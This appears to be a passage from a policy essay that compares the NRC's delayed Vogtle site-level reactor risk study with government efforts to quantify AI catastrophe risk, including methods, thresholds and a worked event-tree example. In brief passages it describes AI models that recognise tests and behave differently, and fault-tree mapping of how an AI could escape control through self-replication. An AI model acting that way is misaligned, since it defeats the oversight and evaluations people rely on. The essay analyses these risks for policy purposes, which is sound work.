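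The team never calculated the site's total risk. Cooper and colleagues write that the total would offer no new insight and that some inputs were missing. A rough sum of their estimates of cancer risk for two reactors, running and shut down, and for the pools is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 1/13 of the health objective. The sum leaves out fires and earthquakes during shutdown, the casks, and any benefit from the new equipment.

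### Fourteen years instead of three

Borchardt estimated that an immediate start would require eight staff members and $2 million in contracts a year for fiscal years 2012 to 2014, or 24 staff-years and $6 million in all. The Reactor Safety Study had taken 70 person-years to analyze two reactors, and it didn't cover fuel pools or shutdown accidents. His estimate therefore looks optimistic, even allowing for better tools and the contractors' work.

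The team had a preliminary model of internal events by May 2013. Parts of the study were still unfinished four years later, when Kuritzky briefed the advisory committee (*Full-Scope Site Level 3 PRA*, 2017). The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* dates the first results to April 2022. Drafts on fires, earthquakes and winds followed in August 2023, on dry casks in July 2024, and on spent fuel pools, the whole site and shutdown accidents between June and September 2025.

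One aim was to learn how much such a study costs, but neither the NRC's 2013 update nor the two 2026 papers give a total. They do not explain the delay either, though the documents suggest several possible causes. The staff had warned in 2011 that it was short of analysts and lacked some of the methods. The commissioners then told the staff to also use the project to test new guidance on expert judgment (Vietti-Cook, 2012, *Staff Requirements*). Borchardt had also predicted that a long project would suffer from turnover, and three of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper on the fuel pools had left the NRC by the time it appeared.

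The drafts attracted little public attention, whereas the first draft of NUREG-1150 had drawn about 800 pages of comments. The PWR Owners Group (2022), which represents owners of pressurized water reactors, commented on the first overview in July 2022. The NRC released its responses to comments on the 2022 and 2023 drafts in September 2025. For the shutdown volumes, the NRC's *L3PRA Project Volume 5 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2026) lists two comments, one of them from the Nuclear Energy Institute.

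By July 2026 all the technical parts were public, but only as drafts. The NRC had planned to publish a summary volume last, and its September 2025 list did not include one.

Adding shutdown to the study was worthwhile. Internal events during shutdown, which NUREG-1150 left out, carry more than half the cancer risk of internal events at a running reactor and nearly twice the expected economic cost. The spent fuel pools carry about 1 percent of the cancer risk of one running reactor. A study of the reactors alone would have included nearly all the risk the team calculated, but the team could not have known that before analyzing the pools.

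The wait also made the results less useful. The NRC (2022) warned that using the reports to assess the risk from the plant "is not appropriate", partly because they describe it as it was in 2012. Two more reactors began commercial operation at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024, so the volume on the risk of the whole site covered only half its reactors when it came out.

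## What the record offers governments that want to quantify AI catastrophe risk

A government that wanted a study of advanced AI on the scale of the Vogtle study would have to work much faster, with less to build on. As of December 2026, no government appears to have published a numerical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The US and British institutes mainly test what AI systems can do. The European Union has gone further by ordering risk models and asking AI companies to estimate risks themselves.

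### What governments have commissioned

The main US body for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its first benchmark with Scale AI has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as open to misuse. The benchmark is meant to help measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. In November NIST published a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*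 (2026). Besides uplift, a risk estimate needs the number of people who would try to do harm and how much harm they would do.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not call for an estimate of the probability of a disaster. Under the order, companies can volunteer to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

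The Energy Department's laboratories, which did much of the reactor work, do not appear to have published an estimate either. The awards in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) are for using AI in science. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum in June gave the Energy Secretary a part in securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing with industry.

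Britain's AI Security Institute borrows more from nuclear engineering. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes using fault trees to map how an AI system might escape human control, then testing for the abilities each path would require. For example, the institute built 50 tasks covering the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. This resembles the first half of a risk assessment, without the probabilities. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also presents test results. Because the institute keeps some of its methods secret, it may have unpublished estimates. It has also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its risk assessment methods, according to *Justification*, a procurement notice on Find Tender.

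The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives AI companies a voluntary way to comply with EU law. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makers of the most advanced models who follow the Code assess the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

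The European Commission has also sought outside help through a tender worth €9.08 million, most of it divided by type of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Under the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the contractors are to hold workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The research group FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and has promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of AI models, none of which has to include a probability. But SecureBio (2026), another member of the consortium, lists SaferAI among its partners, and SaferAI has developed a method for calculating such probabilities.

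Most figures for AI catastrophe risk in public debate are forecasts from outside government. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent. It also reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes. They are also overall judgments, with no calculation from accident sequences for others to check. The AEC relied on similar judgments of accident probability in WASH-740 in 1957.

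### Methods borrowed from reactor studies

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. They then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which may each span a factor of ten, and combine the results in a report card. Broad bands suit scarce data, but they hide modest improvements, because a safeguard that halved a risk would usually leave it in the same band.

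SaferAI's method is closer to a reactor PRA. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), analysts choose representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and method, and break each into steps. They use past attacks to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how those figures would change with an AI model that achieves a given benchmark score. A Monte Carlo calculation turns the estimates into a range for annual damage.

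*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI generally made the attacks more effective, faster and wider in reach. In some scenarios it did this mainly by giving attackers new abilities, and in others by letting them attack more often or making it easier for beginners to join in.

These results depend on how experts translate a test score into a chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC's successful use of expert judgment. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the experts on NUREG-1150 sometimes disagreed sharply. SaferAI has also tried using language models instead of human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are the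 same kind as those being assessed.

Jackson and several of the same colleagues have proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. The network can include defenders' safeguards and is meant to show when a cyber threat crosses a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The number of probabilities required grows quickly. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defense.

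### Numerical limits

Governments would also need to decide how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that capability tests do not necessarily replace risk estimates. A 2025 California law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no numerical limit on its probability.

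Many AI organizations also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. If the baseline is the set of models already available, small increases can accumulate. Ten releases that each add 10 percent to the existing risk multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The NRC's Guide 1.174 partly guards against this by including a plant's total risk in the assessment.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

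Wisakanto and colleagues argue that analysts can break most hardware into parts with known failure rates but cannot easily do the same with a modern AI model. Without such parts, they cannot use a fault tree to calculate the probability that the model itself will fail. They can still use an event tree of what people do with the model, because many of the steps are observable. For example, a controlled trial can compare how far novice hackers get with and without AI. Where such data are missing, the uncertainty widens, as it did when the 1975 team borrowed failure rates from other industries. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, analysts will also find fewer attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline.

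Reactor designs change slowly, whereas a UN scientific panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, it would double five to nine times in the three years that the Reactor Safety Study took. This rules out a slow study, but not the method, as long as analysts can update their estimates when a much better AI model appears. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

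Adversaries are a harder problem, and the reactor studies offer little guidance because they left out sabotage, from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to the Vogtle study. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to count attacks, so adversaries mostly widen the range of the risk estimate. For a rare deliberate catastrophe, such as a biological attack, there may be too few past attempts to support any estimate of frequency. Analysts could still estimate the chance of success and the likely harm if someone tried, as Sandia made conditional estimates for reactor releases.

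An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. If 1,000 tests produce no dangerous action and real use resembles the tests, the rate of such actions is below about three in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, by the same reasoning analysts apply to reactor-years. That limit does not hold if the model can tell tests from real use, and running more of the same tests will not help. Until researchers can rule this out, test results cannot support a statistical estimate of how often a model would misbehave in real use.

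A reactor core contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits any release, and known physics governs how the material escapes. Analysts also broadly agree on the main ways a water-cooled reactor can melt down, although they found some of them only after accidents or outside reviews. For AI there is no comparable limit on the harm or agreed list of failures, least of all for a system that escapes human control. Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough, so a PRA that gives only a lower bound cannot be used to certify that an AI system's total risk is acceptable.

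### A cyberattack as an event tree

Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack water utilities, and a government wants to know how often these attacks would cut off a city's water for more than a week. The numbers in this example are invented. Each range runs from about a third of the best estimate to about three times it.

| Step | Best estimate | Range | Attacks per year that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
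| Criminals make a serious attempt | 20 a year | 6 to 63 a year | 20 |
| They enter the utility's network | 20% | 6% to 63% | 4 |
| They disable the pumps | 10% | 3% to 32% | 0.4 |
| Staff cannot restore the water within a week | 5% | 1.6% to 16% | 0.02 |

The best estimate is 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02 long outages a year, or one in 50 years. The other branches end in less harm. For example, about 0.38 attacks a year disable the pumps but cause only a shorter outage.

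Each of the four estimates has a range of a factor of √10 either way. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and combine to a factor of about (√10)^√4 = 10, so the result ranges from one long outage in 500 years to one in 5 years. But one unknown, such as the skill of next year's models, could make all four estimates too low or too high together. The factors then multiply to (√10)⁴ = 100, and the result ranges from one long outage in 5,000 years to two a year.

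The best estimate also changes if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose a tenth of the attackers have a much better AI agent. They succeed 65, 55 and 32 percent of the time at the three steps after the attempt, compared with 15, 5 and 2 percent for everyone else. The averages are still 20, 10 and 5 percent. But the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step is

0.1 × (0.65 × 0.55 × 0.32) + 0.9 × (0.15 × 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0116,

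instead of 0.001. With 20 attempts a year, a long outage now happens about once in four years instead of once in 50.

This is the same problem as the two emergency pumps that can fail from a common cause. Multiplying the step rates would be correct if analysts had measured each one only among attackers who had passed the earlier steps, but benchmarks often test each skill separately. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Checking every pair of inputs is laborious, since ten inputs make 45 pairs.

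The mistake can also lead a government to choose the wrong safeguard. In this example, a filter that stopped only the least capable nine-tenths of attackers would cut the risk by about 1 percent, because the remaining tenth cause nearly all the long outages. A government that made the mistake would expect the filter to cut the risk by 90 percent.

### The case for and against commissioning estimates

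*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the US government should have insurers price the most severe AI risks. The government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, which is a useful precedent because terrorism involves adversaries. But the precedent shows only that insurers can produce a price, and they have few large attacks to check it against.

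SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* makes a different case, that estimates should show where the risk comes from as well as how large it is, so that defenders can work on the steps that matter most. The reactor studies support this argument, since they were most useful for finding weaknesses that engineers could fix.

Jackson and colleagues favor quantitative models but describe in detail how the results could mislead people. Citing the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, they write that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which makes it a poor fit for AI without major changes. Participants in their workshop doubted that the data justified very detailed models, which may give "a false sense of accuracy". Nobody can check the results against real cases, because the catastrophes being modeled have not happened, and records of near misses are poor.

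Governments could help outsiders check estimates of AI catastrophe risk by collecting incident reports, though these would not reveal every possible catastrophe. Oak Ridge's precursor study was possible only because utilities had reported their malfunctions to the government. Jackson and colleagues recommend shared reporting of AI incidents, with legal protection for those who report in good faith.

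A government would also have to decide who makes the estimates. Under the EU's Code, companies assess their own models, so their assessments need outside review like Sandia's review of the Indian Point study. In the US, the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu criticizes this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. Sandia is one of these centers, so the proposal resembles the NRC's use of the laboratories. However, the centers would assess the government's tests, not estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

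Publishing the estimates is harder for AI than for reactors, because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. But secrecy has drawbacks too, as the NRC and Sandia learned from the dispute over the 1982 casualty figures. Participants in the workshop suggested publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies.

The decision determines how precise an estimate must be. If a government allowed one long water outage per century, neither range in the example would show whether the country was within that limit. The estimates could still help it choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may disagree widely about expected damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. That agreement is good evidence only if the models do not share a mistake, such as treating linked steps as independent.
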